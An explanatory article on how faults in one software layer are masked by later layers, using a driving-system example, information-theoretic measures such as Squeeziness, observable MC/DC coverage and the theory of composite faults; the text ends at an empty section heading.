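# How a fault in one software layer hides a fault in another, and how verification finds combined failures

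## What it means for one layer to hide another layer's fault

Fault masking occurs when a defect in one part of a computer system produces a wrong value but no wrong behaviour, because another part discards the value, compensates for it or happens to offset it. It is common because engineers build software in layers, each of which receives another component's output and passes on its own result. Some layers are designed to absorb mistakes, and others do so by accident. Either way, a test of only the whole system's behaviour can pass while the defect remains, and the defect can do harm later, once the layer that hid it changes or a second defect appears. Designers of fault-tolerant computers have dealt with this for decades, but it takes a different form when one of the layers is a learned model, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

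A simplified driving system with four layers shows how masking works. A learned estimator takes camera images and outputs the distance to the vehicle ahead. A tracking filter combines each new distance with earlier ones and with a model of how vehicles move. A planner takes the filtered distance and sets the speed and braking. An emergency-braking monitor overrides the planner when a collision is close. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 30 m away, but the estimator reports 60 m for one image. The filter has already predicted about 30 m based on the earlier distances. At ten images a second, a jump to 60 m would mean the gap was opening at 300 m/s, so the filter rejects the value as an outlier and passes on its own prediction. The planner receives 30 m, the monitor does not intervene, and the car drives normally.

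### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives widely used definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure occurs when a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. On that drive, the fault was the estimator's wrong behaviour on certain images, the error was the value of 60 m, and there was no failure because the car did what it should. On an image that the estimator handles well, the same fault produces no error, and the paper calls it dormant. A dormant fault is not masked, because there is no error to hide.

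Whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The estimator's output of 60 m is a failure of the estimator, but an external fault for the filter that receives it. Drawing the boundary around the whole car is simplest, because then only the car's behaviour on the road can count as a failure.

Other documents put the terms "error", "fault" and "failure" in a different order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an ISO standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the result of that error in the software. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) follows reliability-engineering usage, in which a fault is the state of an item that can no longer perform its function, so the fault usually comes after the failure.

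### A definition of masking

Let f be the correct version of a layer, f′ the faulty version that engineers actually installed, g all the layers after it, and x an input. The later layers mask the fault on x when

f′(x) ≠ f(x), and g(f′(x)) still meets the system's requirement.

The first condition means there is an error, and the second means there is no failure. In the example, f(x) is 30 m, f′(x) is 60 m, and g consists of the filter, the planner and the monitor.

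*An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) explains that a test finds a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the code produces a wrong internal state, and that state leads to a wrong output. The paper uses the testing term "failed error propagation" for cases where only the last step is missing, which is masking. "Coincidental correctness" is a wider term that also includes runs where the faulty code executed but never produced a wrong state.

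The second condition requires the result to be acceptable, even if it differs from the fault-free result. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018) uses a stricter definition, in which the fault-free specification must be able to reproduce every behaviour of the faulty system. *Application-Level Resilience Modeling for HPC Fault Tolerance* (Guo, He and Li, 2017) accepts any outcome that is good enough for the application, which can mean an exact number or only a solver that converges within a threshold. The looser definition suits a car, since no two drives match to the millimetre, but it makes whether a fault counts as hidden depend on how somebody wrote the requirement.

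Whether later layers mask a fault can depend on the requirement. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, analyse a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle under the rule a = v² / (2(d − 5)), where v is the speed and d the distance. The rule gives the constant braking needed to stop 5 m behind the vehicle, and their example limits it to 8 m/s². At 15 m/s with 30 m to go, this is 4.5 m/s². If the estimator doubles every distance from the first image on, the filter never receives a jump to reject, and braking starts at only about 2.0 m/s² and increases as the gap closes. With the monitor disconnected and no reaction delay, the braking reaches its limit and the car stops 0.7 m behind the vehicle. The later layers have masked the fault if the requirement is only to avoid a collision, but not if the car must stop 5 m short. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection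 for Autonomous Vehicles*, counted any gap under 1 m as a safety hazard, which would include this stop.

Whether one layer hides another's fault depends on the input x as much as on the requirement. Jha and colleagues corrupted values inside driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu while it drove a simulated car, for instance by doubling or halving a position or a speed. About 5,000 random experiments over several weeks produced no hazard. They attribute this to constant recalculation from fresh sensor data, to filtering and smoothing, and to most moments of a drive not being dangerous. They then used a statistical model of the Baidu software to choose which value to corrupt and when. Of 561 faults chosen this way, each a single corrupted value, 460 caused a hazard. A claim that a fault is masked must therefore specify the inputs, and a long run of harmless random trials is weak evidence about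 the moments when a fault would be dangerous. The share of faults that cause hazards also varies between studies. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) reports that 1,316 of the 3,678 faults that took effect in targeted injections led to hazards.

For a layer with memory, x has to be a whole sequence of inputs. The tracker that Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe keeps a vehicle on its list until the detector has missed it for a set number of consecutive frames. One missed frame does not change the tracker's output, but a long enough run of them removes the vehicle from the list.

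### When the layer is a learned model

The definition so far needs f, which a learned model lacks. Ordinary code can naturally be compared with a correct version, and *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) defines a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code that can trigger an error. But nobody wrote a correct version of the distance estimator. Its program may run exactly as its programmers intended, with the weights that training produced, and still output 60 m. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of a well-defined specification first among the problems with learned perception. Writing one afterwards is typically infeasible, according to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, because the network computes a very complex function over inputs as large as images, and engineers cannot inspect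 its logic as they would a conventional program's.

Engineers can judge the learned model by its output. Let h be the model and A(x) the set of acceptable outputs for input x. The model has a fault if h(x) lies outside A(x) for some input in its intended use. The later layers mask that fault on x when h(x) lies outside A(x) but their output, g(h(x)), still meets the system's requirement.

A(x) can come from two sources. One is ground truth, the real state of the world. For example, the estimate must lie within 2 m of the measured distance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima define perception errors against ground truth but point out that prediction and planning have none. Several futures are possible at any moment, so we can only check whether a predictor left out a likely future, or how far a plan departs from the desired driving policy.

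The other source is a requirement on the output, derived from what the rest of the system can tolerate. In the main scenario of Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s from 117.5 m away, which takes at most 150 frames. If the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of those frames, the misses cannot cause a collision, provided the speed and distance values are otherwise perfect and nothing reacts late.

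The two standards can give different results for the same drive. Eighteen missed frames are eighteen masked errors when compared with ground truth, but they are not a fault under the requirement because they fall within its limit of 19. Relying on the requirement is convenient but a little dangerous, because the limit depends on how many missed frames the present planner and brakes can tolerate, and engineers have to derive it again if either changes. Ground truth is the better standard for finding hidden faults when it is available. It rarely is on the road, since a car that already had the true distance would not need the estimator, so engineers have to get it from a simulator or from recordings with separately measured distances.

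### Discarding, correcting and cancelling

A later layer can discard an error, as the tracking filter does with the single reading of 60 m, which then has no further effect. This can happen without any check for mistakes. Guo and colleagues give cases from scientific programs in which an assignment overwrites the corrupted number, or the program adds it to a number so much larger that the corruption makes no difference. More generally, a layer that maps many inputs to the same output loses information, which can include the error.

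A later layer can also correct an error after it has had an effect. Without the filter, the one bad reading reaches the planner, which brakes at 2.0 m/s² instead of 4.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The next image gives the right distance, the required braking rises to about 4.7 m/s², and the car still stops 5 m short. Jha and colleagues recorded the same thing on a larger scale. When they corrupted the throttle command in 30 consecutive frames, the simulated car sped up, and the software braked until it had undone the effect. Correction takes time, though, and in another run with 30 corrupted frames, the car had too little time left to stop.

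The remaining possibility is that a second fault cancels the error. Suppose the estimator doubles every distance and the planner, because of a wrong conversion factor, halves every distance it receives. The car then brakes correctly, although neither layer protects against the other's fault, and repairing only one of them makes the braking worse.

Two or more faults can also combine to cause a compounded failure, which none of them would cause alone. The table applies the braking rule to several combinations, again at 15 m/s with a stopped vehicle 30 m ahead, no reaction delay and the monitor disconnected.

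| Faults present | Braking (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | Stops 5 m short |
| Estimator doubles distances | 2.0, rising to 8 | Stops 0.7 m short |
| Planner halves distances | 8 at once | Brakes much too hard |
| Estimator doubles, planner halves | 4.5 | Stops 5 m short |
| Planner never brakes above 5 m/s² | 4.5 | Stops 5 m short |
| Estimator doubles, planner never brakes above 5 m/s² | 2.0, rising to 5 | Hits the vehicle at 4.6 m/s |

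Under a "no collision" requirement, a test with only one of the faults in the last row passes. The doubled distance causes no collision because the planner can still brake hard. The braking limit stays dormant because this approach needs only 4.5 m/s². When both faults are present, the limit removes the braking reserve that hid the doubled distance. Avižienis and colleagues remark that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults.

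### Masking with and without a record

Some masking is deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish protective redundancy, which designers add so that errors do not become failures, from unintentional redundancy, which has the same effect without being planned and which they think is nearly impossible to keep out of a system. The filter's rejection of outliers is protective redundancy. The planner's rule is unintentional redundancy because it recalculates the braking at every step for ordinary reasons and only incidentally saves a car with doubled distances.

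For verification, it matters most whether the masking leaves a record. One version of the tracking filter might log that it received 60 m, predicted 30 m and rejected the value, while another drops the value silently. The two cars drive identically and both pass the test. The log gives engineers a defect report against the estimator, but without it they will reasonably read the passed test as evidence that all four layers work. Engineers use a system test to infer the health of the parts from the behaviour of the whole, and silent masking makes that inference unreliable. The fault is then latent, meaning that it is present but unreported.

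Masking can hide faults even in a well-designed system. Avižienis and colleagues warn that it can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the redundancy it relies on, which is why practical systems generally combine it with error detection. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that fault-tolerance mechanisms can keep faults in AI systems undiscovered for some time. The emergency-braking monitor can hide the estimator's fault in the same way if nobody counts how often it brakes. Accidental masking is even harder to notice, because nobody writes a log message for masking they did not expect. Even when a rejected reading is logged, the estimator's fault remains latent if no engineer reads the log.

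## How an error disappears on its way through later layers

On a single input, later layers either mask a fault or they don't. Over many tests, masking becomes a matter of probability, and that probability determines how many tests engineers need. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described a way to estimate it. The letters stand for propagation, infection and execution, the three steps that lead from running the faulty code (execution) through a wrong internal state (infection) to a wrong output (propagation). For a randomly chosen test,

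P(visible failure) = P(execution) × P(infection) × P(propagation),

where each probability after the first assumes that the step before it has happened.

Suppose the driving system's estimator contains a coding mistake in a routine that runs only at night. Half of the test drives are at night, so P(execution) is 0.5. The routine produces a wrong distance on one night drive in ten, so P(infection) is 0.1. Only one in fifty of these wrong distances makes the car misbehave, because the filter, planner and monitor absorb the rest, so P(propagation) is 0.02. The product is 0.001, or one visible failure per thousand drives. The chance that n independent drives all pass is 0.999ⁿ, so engineers need about 3,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

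If they check the distance before it enters the filter, propagation no longer matters, so the probability per drive rises to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 59 drives are enough.

This assumes that the check detects every wrong distance. Patel and colleagues point out that a later version of the model makes this a fourth condition, requiring the test oracle, which decides whether a result is correct, to detect the error. An oracle with a tolerance of 2 m will accept 31 m when the true distance is 30 m.

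*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes how testers estimate the three probabilities. For execution, they count how often tests reach a piece of code. For infection, they make altered copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small change to the code, and see how often these changes corrupt the internal state. For propagation, they corrupt the state directly and see how often the output changes. The last two estimates depend on the alterations the testers choose, and real mistakes may behave differently.

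### Collisions

In *Squeeziness*, Clark and Hierons (2011) use a small program to show how a wrong state can disappear. The correct version adds 2 to a number x, and the faulty version multiplies x by 3. Both versions then replace a positive result with its remainder after division by 4 and leave any other result unchanged.

With an input of 3, the correct version computes 5 and the faulty one computes 9. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the test passes. Clark and Hierons call it a collision when two different states lead to the same output. With an input of 4, the intermediate values are 6 and 12, which leave remainders of 2 and 0, so the test exposes the fault. An input of 1 gives 3 in both versions, so there is no infection.

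Over the whole numbers from 1 to 100, every test executes the fault, 99 produce a wrong state, and 50 of those 99 produce a wrong output. The other 49, the odd numbers above 1, all collide, so their wrong states still produce the right output. A tester who tried only odd numbers in this range would never find the fault.

A deterministic program can't mask a fault if its later steps never turn different internal states into the same output and only the exact fault-free output counts as correct. If several outputs are acceptable, as with the car, a faulty state can produce a different output that still counts as correct.

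### Measuring the loss of information

Clark and Hierons measure how much information a layer loses through collisions. They use entropy, the standard measure of information:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The entropy H of n equally likely values is log₂ n bits, so eight such values carry 3 bits. The Squeeziness of a layer is H(input) − H(output).

Suppose the estimator reports distance as one of eight equally likely codes, and the next layer only distinguishes between "near" and "far", with four codes in each group. The input carries 3 bits and the output carries 1, so the layer loses 2 bits. Three of the seven wrong codes fall in the same group as the right one, so if all wrong codes are equally likely, an error disappears 3 times in 7. With four groups of two codes, the layer loses only 1 bit, and an error disappears 1 time in 7.

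| Layer | Bits in | Bits out | Squeeziness | Share of bits lost | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 codes, no grouping | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 codes to 4 equal groups | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1/7 |
| 8 codes to 2 equal groups | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 3/7 |
| 16 codes to 4 equal groups | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1/5 |

An older measure, the domain-to-range ratio, divides the number of inputs by the number of outputs, so it doesn't reflect how evenly a layer groups its inputs. Clark and Hierons compare two ways of reducing six inputs to two outputs. The ratio is 3 in both cases, but an even split loses 1.585 bits of information and a split of five and one loses 1.935 bits. The chance that two different inputs produce the same output is 0.40 for the even split and 0.67 for the uneven one.

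They then compared the measures on randomly generated functions. They fixed the number of inputs at values from 100,000 to 100 million, divided the inputs into groups of random size, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. They reported a correlation above 0.96 between Squeeziness and the chance of a collision, against 0.58 to 0.89 for the domain-to-range ratio. Squeeziness and the chance of a collision are both calculated from the same group sizes, so the strong correlation doesn't tell us much about actual software.

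Squeeziness also doesn't account for the kind of error a fault produces. For example, the eight codes could be numbered 0 to 7, with 0 to 3 meaning "near" and 4 to 7 meaning "far". If a fault always makes the code one too high, the error disappears in six of the seven cases, because only the step from 3 to 4 changes the group. If a fault always shifts the code by four, the error never disappears. The layer loses 2 bits either way. Engineers can therefore use squeeziness to identify layers that might hide errors, but not to predict whether a particular fault will stay hidden.

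Squeeziness is also hard to compare between layers with different numbers of inputs. The layers in the last two rows of the table have the same Squeeziness, but the larger one is less than half as likely to produce a collision. In *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019) therefore divide the loss by H(input) to get the share of bits lost. When they let the number of inputs vary at random, the correlation between plain Squeeziness and collisions fell to between −0.20 and 0.02, while the correlation for the normalised version stayed at 0.995 or higher. When they also varied the maximum group size, the correlations were 0.56 to 0.67 for the plain version and 0.92 to 0.98 for the normalised one.

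There is less evidence from programs, but it is still favourable. *Squeeziness for non-deterministic systems* (Ibias and Núñez, 2023) cites an earlier study of 30 programs and more than 7 million tests, which found a rank correlation of about 0.95 between Squeeziness and failed error propagation. That study measured Squeeziness only for the code after a known fault. Testers usually don't know where the fault is, so Patel and colleagues asked whether a single figure for the whole program would be enough.

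The experiment used 18 small C programs, totalling 682 lines, and 103 mutants, with at most one mutant per statement. Each mutant was run on 5,000 random inputs to measure how often a wrong internal state still led to the right output. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.77 with whole-program Squeeziness. Normalising Squeeziness made no difference because every program had the same number of test inputs. The best of the more detailed measures reached only 0.78 and took much more computation. It calculates the information loss separately from each mutated statement onwards and weights states by how often the tests produce them.

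The measure that takes less computation seems good enough for deciding which programs need more testing. But the sample was only 18 programs, all of which accept only numbers as input. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers couldn't use another 113 programs, in many cases because their tool produced no workable mutants or the runs took too long.

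Ibias and Núñez extended the measure to systems that can respond to the same input in several permitted ways. In their setup, one component passes a sequence of values to another, and the tester sees only what enters the first and what leaves the second. The tester can miss a wrong intermediate sequence if it leads to an output that the correct system might also have produced. The extended measure counts such cases as well as ordinary collisions. In simulations, its correlation with failed error propagation was above 0.9 for more than 88% of the systems.

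### How often errors disappear in real programs

Measured rates of failed error propagation differ so much that no single figure is useful. Jahangirova and colleagues list earlier results that range from 9.85%, for 1,408 mutants of C programs, to 78%, for 12 real faults in one C program. They also cite Wassim Masri and his colleagues, who planted 148 faults in Java and C programs and found rates of 56.4% for coincidental correctness and 15.7% for failed error propagation. The gap between those two rates suggests that the faulty code often ran without producing any wrong state.

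Another often-cited result from Masri is that 60% or more of the tests were affected in 13% of the programs. Clark et al. and Patel et al. give this as a figure for coincidental correctness, while Ibias and Núñez give it for failed error propagation alone. Coincidental correctness is the wider and safer reading, and it makes the figure an upper limit on masking.

Jahangirova and colleagues ran their own experiment on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects and their repairs. They first tested single methods, the named units that make up Java programs. They generated up to about 1,000 tests for each faulty method and compared its internal values with those of the repaired version. Out of 258,372 runs, 139,010 showed a difference outside the method. The remaining runs had no internal difference either, so they found no failed propagation. When they replaced the real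 bugs with 1,125 mutants, the rate of failed propagation rose to 3.7%.

One reason for the zero is that many real bugs are at the exit of a method, where a wrong value has no later steps to pass through. In 35% of the methods, the repair changed a return statement or added a condition that ends the method early.

The result changed in tests of a whole system, Closure Compiler, which shortens JavaScript files. The tests compared the files that its faulty and repaired versions produced. The inputs reached 22 of the 132 available bugs, in 528 runs. The output file differed in 424 of those runs. In another 60, or 11.4% of the 528 runs, the fault corrupted an internal value but the output was identical.

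This is weak evidence that longer chains of layers hide more errors. The 60 cases came from four bugs, and 41 of the cases came from a single bug. Defects4J also contains only bugs that somebody noticed and repaired, so it is unlikely to include a fault that later layers nearly always mask.

The compiler's rate shouldn't be applied to a car either. Of the 484 runs with a wrong internal value, 88% produced a different output, compared with 2% in the night-driving example. But a compiler writes out a whole file, and almost any internal difference can change some part of it. A system that outputs only a speed and a braking force has far fewer output values for an error to change.

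### Layers that lose information in AI systems

Several ordinary steps in AI systems reduce many values to a few, and each can absorb errors.

Clamping limits a value to a range. The planner in the running example never brakes harder than 8 m/s². When the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the planner brakes at this limit for any vehicle closer than about 19 m. If the vehicle is 18 m away and the estimator reports 10 m, the car still brakes at 8 m/s², just as it would with the correct distance.

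Rounding can remove an error or make it larger. If a layer rounds distances to the nearest 0.5 m, an error of 0.2 m disappears about 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it pushes the value over a rounding boundary and grows to 0.5 m.

A classifier that reports only its top class discards the scores behind it. If an error changes the scores from 0.70 for "vehicle", 0.20 for "pedestrian" and 0.10 for "cyclist" to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the classifier still reports "vehicle", but a much smaller further error would now change the answer.

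Smoothing over time weakens brief errors. If a layer averages the distances from the last ten images, a single reading of 60 m instead of 30 m raises the average to 33 m for ten images. The next layer removes this 3 m error if it rounds to the nearest 10 m. An error that lasts for all ten images passes through at full size.

An error can also disappear inside a neural network when a hardware fault flips one bit of a stored number. Many networks contain a step that replaces every negative value with zero. Suppose a network stores −20 as an 8-bit signed integer just before this step. Flipping any of the seven lower bits gives another negative number, which the step also replaces with zero, so the error disappears. Flipping the sign bit gives 108, which continues through the network.

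Choosing the top-scoring class at the end can mask some of the remaining errors. If the final scores are 90 for "vehicle" and 40 for the runner-up, six of the eight possible single-bit flips in the 90 leave "vehicle" in first place. The other two reduce the score to 26 or −38 and change the answer. In both examples, most flips are harmless but a few immediately produce a large error, so an average masking rate gives little information about the harmful flips.

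Guo and colleagues list machine learning among the fields where programs tolerate corrupted data because they don't need exact results. Their experiments, however, used numerical benchmark programs, not neural networks. They repeatedly picked a random instruction, flipped a random bit in its result and checked whether the program's final outcome was still correct. For the three benchmarks whose results they quote, the outcome was correct in 62% to 91% of tests.

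Those rates varied surprisingly between sets of tests. One benchmark had a correct outcome in 62% of 1,000 tests but in 78% of 6,000. Chance alone would normally move a result from 1,000 independent tests by about 3 percentage points, so something else about the procedure probably differed between the two sets. Guo and colleagues take this as a reason to analyse the masking operations directly. Anyone who quotes a masking rate for a neural network should at least check that repeated campaigns agree.

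### Requiring a test to have a visible effect

Testers can also choose tests that prevent masking. Software for critical avionics has to meet a coverage criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a basic true-or-false value, and a decision is a logical expression made of one or more conditions. The tests must make every condition both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the result of its decision on its own. However, MC/DC doesn't require that result to affect anything a tester checks.

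Whalen, Gay and colleagues, in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2013), show the gap with two lines of logic. In terms of an emergency-braking monitor, they could read:

- warning = camera or radar
- brake = warning and armed

Suppose a programmer writes "camera and radar" by mistake. The following four tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Camera | Radar | Armed | Warning: correct / faulty | Brake: correct / faulty |
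|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | true / false | false / false |
| false | true | false | true / false | false / false |
| false | false | true | false / false | false / false |
| true | true | true | true / true | true / true |

The fault produces a wrong warning in two tests, but the monitor isn't armed in either, so the brake output is right every time. Changing "armed" to true in the first test exposes the fault.

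Observable MC/DC requires, for each condition, one test in which forcing it to true would change a checked output and another in which forcing it to false would do so. Running altered copies of the program for every condition would be slow, so Whalen and colleagues attach a tag to each condition and follow it through the calculation. If the tag reaches a checked output, they count the requirement as met. This slightly overcounts, for example when both branches of an "if" statement assign the same value, because the tag still reaches the output although the condition has no effect.

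They tried the criterion on four avionics subsystems from Rockwell Collins and on a microwave oven controller. For each system they made 250 mutants, removed those that behaved exactly like the original, and generated ten sets of tests for each criterion. The table gives the median share of mutants that the tests exposed in versions of the software that store many intermediate results.

| System | MC/DC, outputs checked | Observable MC/DC, outputs checked | MC/DC, all variables checked | Median number of tests: MC/DC / observable |
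|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display 1 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 26 / 236 |
| Cockpit display 2 | 77% | 96% | 92% | 40 / 43 |
| Lateral flight guidance | 55% | 95% | 96% | 51 / 47 |
| Vertical flight guidance | 41% | 98% | 86% | 152 / 228 |
| Microwave oven | 59% | 93% | 89% | 22 / 36 |

The jump from 3% to 91% came with nine times as many tests, which must explain part of it. But the lateral guidance system gained 40 percentage points with slightly fewer tests, so test count can't explain everything. Checking every internal variable closes most of the gap for ordinary MC/DC, which suggests that masking is the main cause. Whalen and colleagues say that checking every variable is often impractical.

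The structure of the code also affects how many errors the tests expose. When the researchers merged the intermediate results into longer expressions, the share of mutants that ordinary MC/DC exposed in the first display system rose from 3% to 82%, and the number of tests rose from 26 to 450. The share for observable MC/DC fell only slightly, from 91% to 88%.

The main drawback is that some requirements become impossible to meet. In the microwave controller, 31% of the observable requirements were impossible for any test to meet, compared with about 1% for ordinary MC/DC. Whalen and colleagues used a tool to prove which requirements were impossible, but a team without one might have to justify each missing test by hand. That work can still be useful, because an impossible requirement can reveal dead code or a condition that never influences the output. The criterion also needs explicit logical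 conditions, so engineers can apply it to the code of the planner and the monitor but not to the learned weights of the distance estimator.

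## How two faults cancel or reinforce each other

When a system contains two faults, tests of each one alone may not predict what they do together. A two-line program is enough to show the possibilities. It takes a number x and limits it to the range from 0 to 100:

- y = max(x, 0)
- z = min(y, 100)

The first line replaces negative numbers with 0, and the second replaces numbers above 100 with 100. The table lists one fault for each line and gives the output z for a single test.

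| Interaction | Fault in line 1 | Fault in line 2 | x | Correct z | Only line 1 faulty | Only line 2 faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | y = max(x, 1) | z = min(y, 90) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One hides the other | y = max(x, 0) + 10 | z = min(y, 100) − 10 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Fail only together | y = max(x, 0) + 10 | z = min(y, 120) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
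| One triggers the next | y = x | z = min(abs(y), 100) | −30 | 0 | −30 | 0 | 30 |

Independent faults do not affect each other's failures. The wrong minimum of 1 matters only for x below 1, and the wrong limit of 90 matters only for x above 90, so the tests that fail with both faults present are exactly those that fail with either fault alone.

In the second row, one line adds 10 and the other subtracts it, so the test passes. If an engineer finds the extra 10 and correctly removes it, the output changes from 50 to 40 and the test starts to fail, so the repair can easily look like the cause. The faults also don't cancel for every input. At x = 95, the second line limits 105 to 100 before it subtracts 10, so the output is 90 instead of 95.

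The third row is a compounded failure. The correct limit of 100 removes the extra 10, and the wrong limit of 120 does no harm as long as y stays at 100. The doubled distance and the weak brakes in the earlier driving example combined in the same way.

In the last row, the first line is missing its check for negative numbers, and the second takes the absolute value by mistake. The second fault can't cause a failure by itself, because a correct first line never passes on a negative number. Without the check, −30 gets through and the second line turns it into 30. If these numbers were speeds, only −30 would look suspicious, so the second fault also makes the first harder to find.

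### Debugging and repair

Al-Bataineh (2025), in *Debugging the Undebuggable*, calls such interactions masking, synergy and cascading, and regards them as a large part of why programs with several faults are so hard to debug and repair. He proposes a formal model in which tools would treat faults as a network of influences instead of looking for each one in isolation.

Suppose an automatic repair tool is run on the cancelling pair with two tests, x = 50 and x = 95, and looks for a change to one line that makes both pass. Correctly repairing only one line makes both tests fail. But if the tool changes the limit in the second line from 100 to 110 and leaves the subtraction in place, the program gives the right output for every x, so the tool would accept the change. Both lines would still be wrong, and any other part of the software that reads y would still get a value 10 too high.

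*Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) found that a fault-locating tool's results on programs with one fault did not generally predict its results on programs with several. It compared dynamic slicing, which traces a wrong output back to the statements that influenced it, with statistical debugging, which scores each statement by how often failing and passing tests run it. Slicing was 15% more effective than Tarantula, one of the statistical formulas, on programs with a single fault, but Tarantula was 19% more effective on programs with multiple faults.

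Much of the evidence on such tools comes from single faults. Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs that Jahangirova and colleagues used, deliberately isolates each bug. *Searching for Multi-Fault Programs in Defects4J* (2021) points out that the isolation makes the collection unsuitable for studying faults that affect the same tests, and extends it with real programs that contain several faults.

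### The coupling effect

Testing every combination of faults quickly becomes impractical. A program with 1,000 possible single faults has 499,500 possible pairs. Testers therefore assume that tests which detect all the simple faults in a program will also detect a high percentage of the complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed this assumption, called the coupling effect, in 1978. Mutation testing depends on the coupling effect because it grades a set of tests by how many single-change mutants they detect. Mälardalen University's *EXACT Experimental Analysis of the Coupling Effect Hypothesis in Software Testing* warns that, without the effect, mutation testing would not reliably show whether a program's tests were thorough.

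*Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* (Offutt, 1992) studied one class of software faults, and all its results supported the assumption. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) summarises that work and earlier experiments by Lipton and colleagues. Tests that were sufficient for single-change mutants also detected mutants with more than one change (higher-order mutants), including up to 99% of those with two changes and 99% of a sample with three.

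A second change usually takes a program further from the correct version. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (Oh, Lee and Yoo, 2021) cites Offutt's finding that about 10% of single-change mutants behave exactly like the original program, but only about 1% of those with two changes do. Mutants are an imperfect substitute for real faults, though. Gopinath and colleagues cite a study in which mutants did not adequately represent up to 27% of real faults.

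Researchers have studied combined faults in Boolean specifications, which consist of true-or-false conditions, with proofs as well as experiments. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004), in *Fault Classes and Fault Coupling in Boolean Specifications*, confusingly use "fault coupling" to mean that tests detect faults in isolation but not in combination. They proved that this does not occur for some important classes of fault in expressions that use only a restricted set of Boolean operators. Lau and Liu (2024), in *Detecting double faults related to terms in Boolean expression*, showed that the single-fault testing strategies they studied always detect double faults related to terms, the groups of conditions that an expression joins with "or".

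Outside such limits, exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two sensors, a camera and a radar, reports an obstacle. A coding mistake makes the alarm ignore the camera at night. A test in which both sensors report an obstacle at night detects this mistake, because the alarm sounds when it shouldn't. The same test would detect a mistake that made the alarm ignore only the radar at night. With both mistakes, the alarm ignores both sensors and stays silent, which is correct in this case, so the test passes. But the alarm also stays silent at night when only the camera reports an obstacle, although it should sound.

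### The theory of composite faults

Gopinath and colleagues replace the coupling effect with a more precise claim, the composite fault hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a test that detects a fault in isolation will, with high probability, still detect it when other faults are present. Unlike the coupling effect, it doesn't require the individual faults to be simple or the tests to find every simple fault first.

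The theory treats a program as a function g followed by a function h. It assumes that each function always returns a result, that it has a finite number of possible inputs and outputs, and that a faulty version accepts and returns the same types of value as the correct one. One fault turns g into g′ and another turns h into h′. The theory concerns how often h′ hides the fault in g′ on a test that would otherwise detect it.

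The calculation is short:

1. The test detects g′ when h is correct, so g′ must pass a wrong value to h.
2. The fault stays hidden only if h′ turns this wrong value into the output that the correct program would give.
3. If h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are nᵐ possible functions that could take its place.
4. Fixing the output for one input leaves nᵐ⁻¹ of them.
5. If all the functions are equally likely, the chance of masking is nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ = 1/n.

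With 3 possible inputs and 10 possible outputs, for example, there are 1,000 functions, and 100 of them hide the fault.

An earlier theory by Wah suggested that the coupling effect weakens as a system grows. Gopinath and colleagues predict that the share of tests giving the right output stays at 1/n for a longer chain of faulty functions, if each function has n possible outputs. With n = 10, one test in ten gives the right output after the first masking opportunity. The next faulty function keeps a tenth of those right (1% of all tests) and accidentally corrects a tenth of the rest (9%), so the total is still 10%. Their theory merges any correct function in the chain with a faulty neighbour, on the grounds that the tests have already detected each fault by itself. It therefore leaves out faults that correct layers always hide.

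All this applies only to weak interaction, in which the faults are in separable pieces of code and one affects the other only by changing its input. In strong interaction, the faults can't be separated this way. Gopinath and colleagues describe a function that swaps two values, so that (3, 7) becomes (7, 3). One fault in the function produces (3, 3) and another produces (7, 7). Both faults together produce (3, 7), which no sequence of the two single faults could produce, because each loses one of the values. Gopinath and colleagues therefore treat the combination as a new fault.

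For weak interaction, Gopinath and colleagues also argue that a pair of faults can fail only on inputs where at least one of them fails alone. This claim is too strong when the second function masks errors. The extra 10 and the limit of 120 in the table are in separate lines and interact only through y, yet the input x = 100 fails only when both are present. The argument depends on the extra 10 leaving y unchanged whenever it causes no failure. Gopinath and colleagues say that the bound does not hold for loops in which a faulty function receives its own earlier results. A driving system is such a loop, because its braking changes the next distance it measures.

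### Layers with very few outputs

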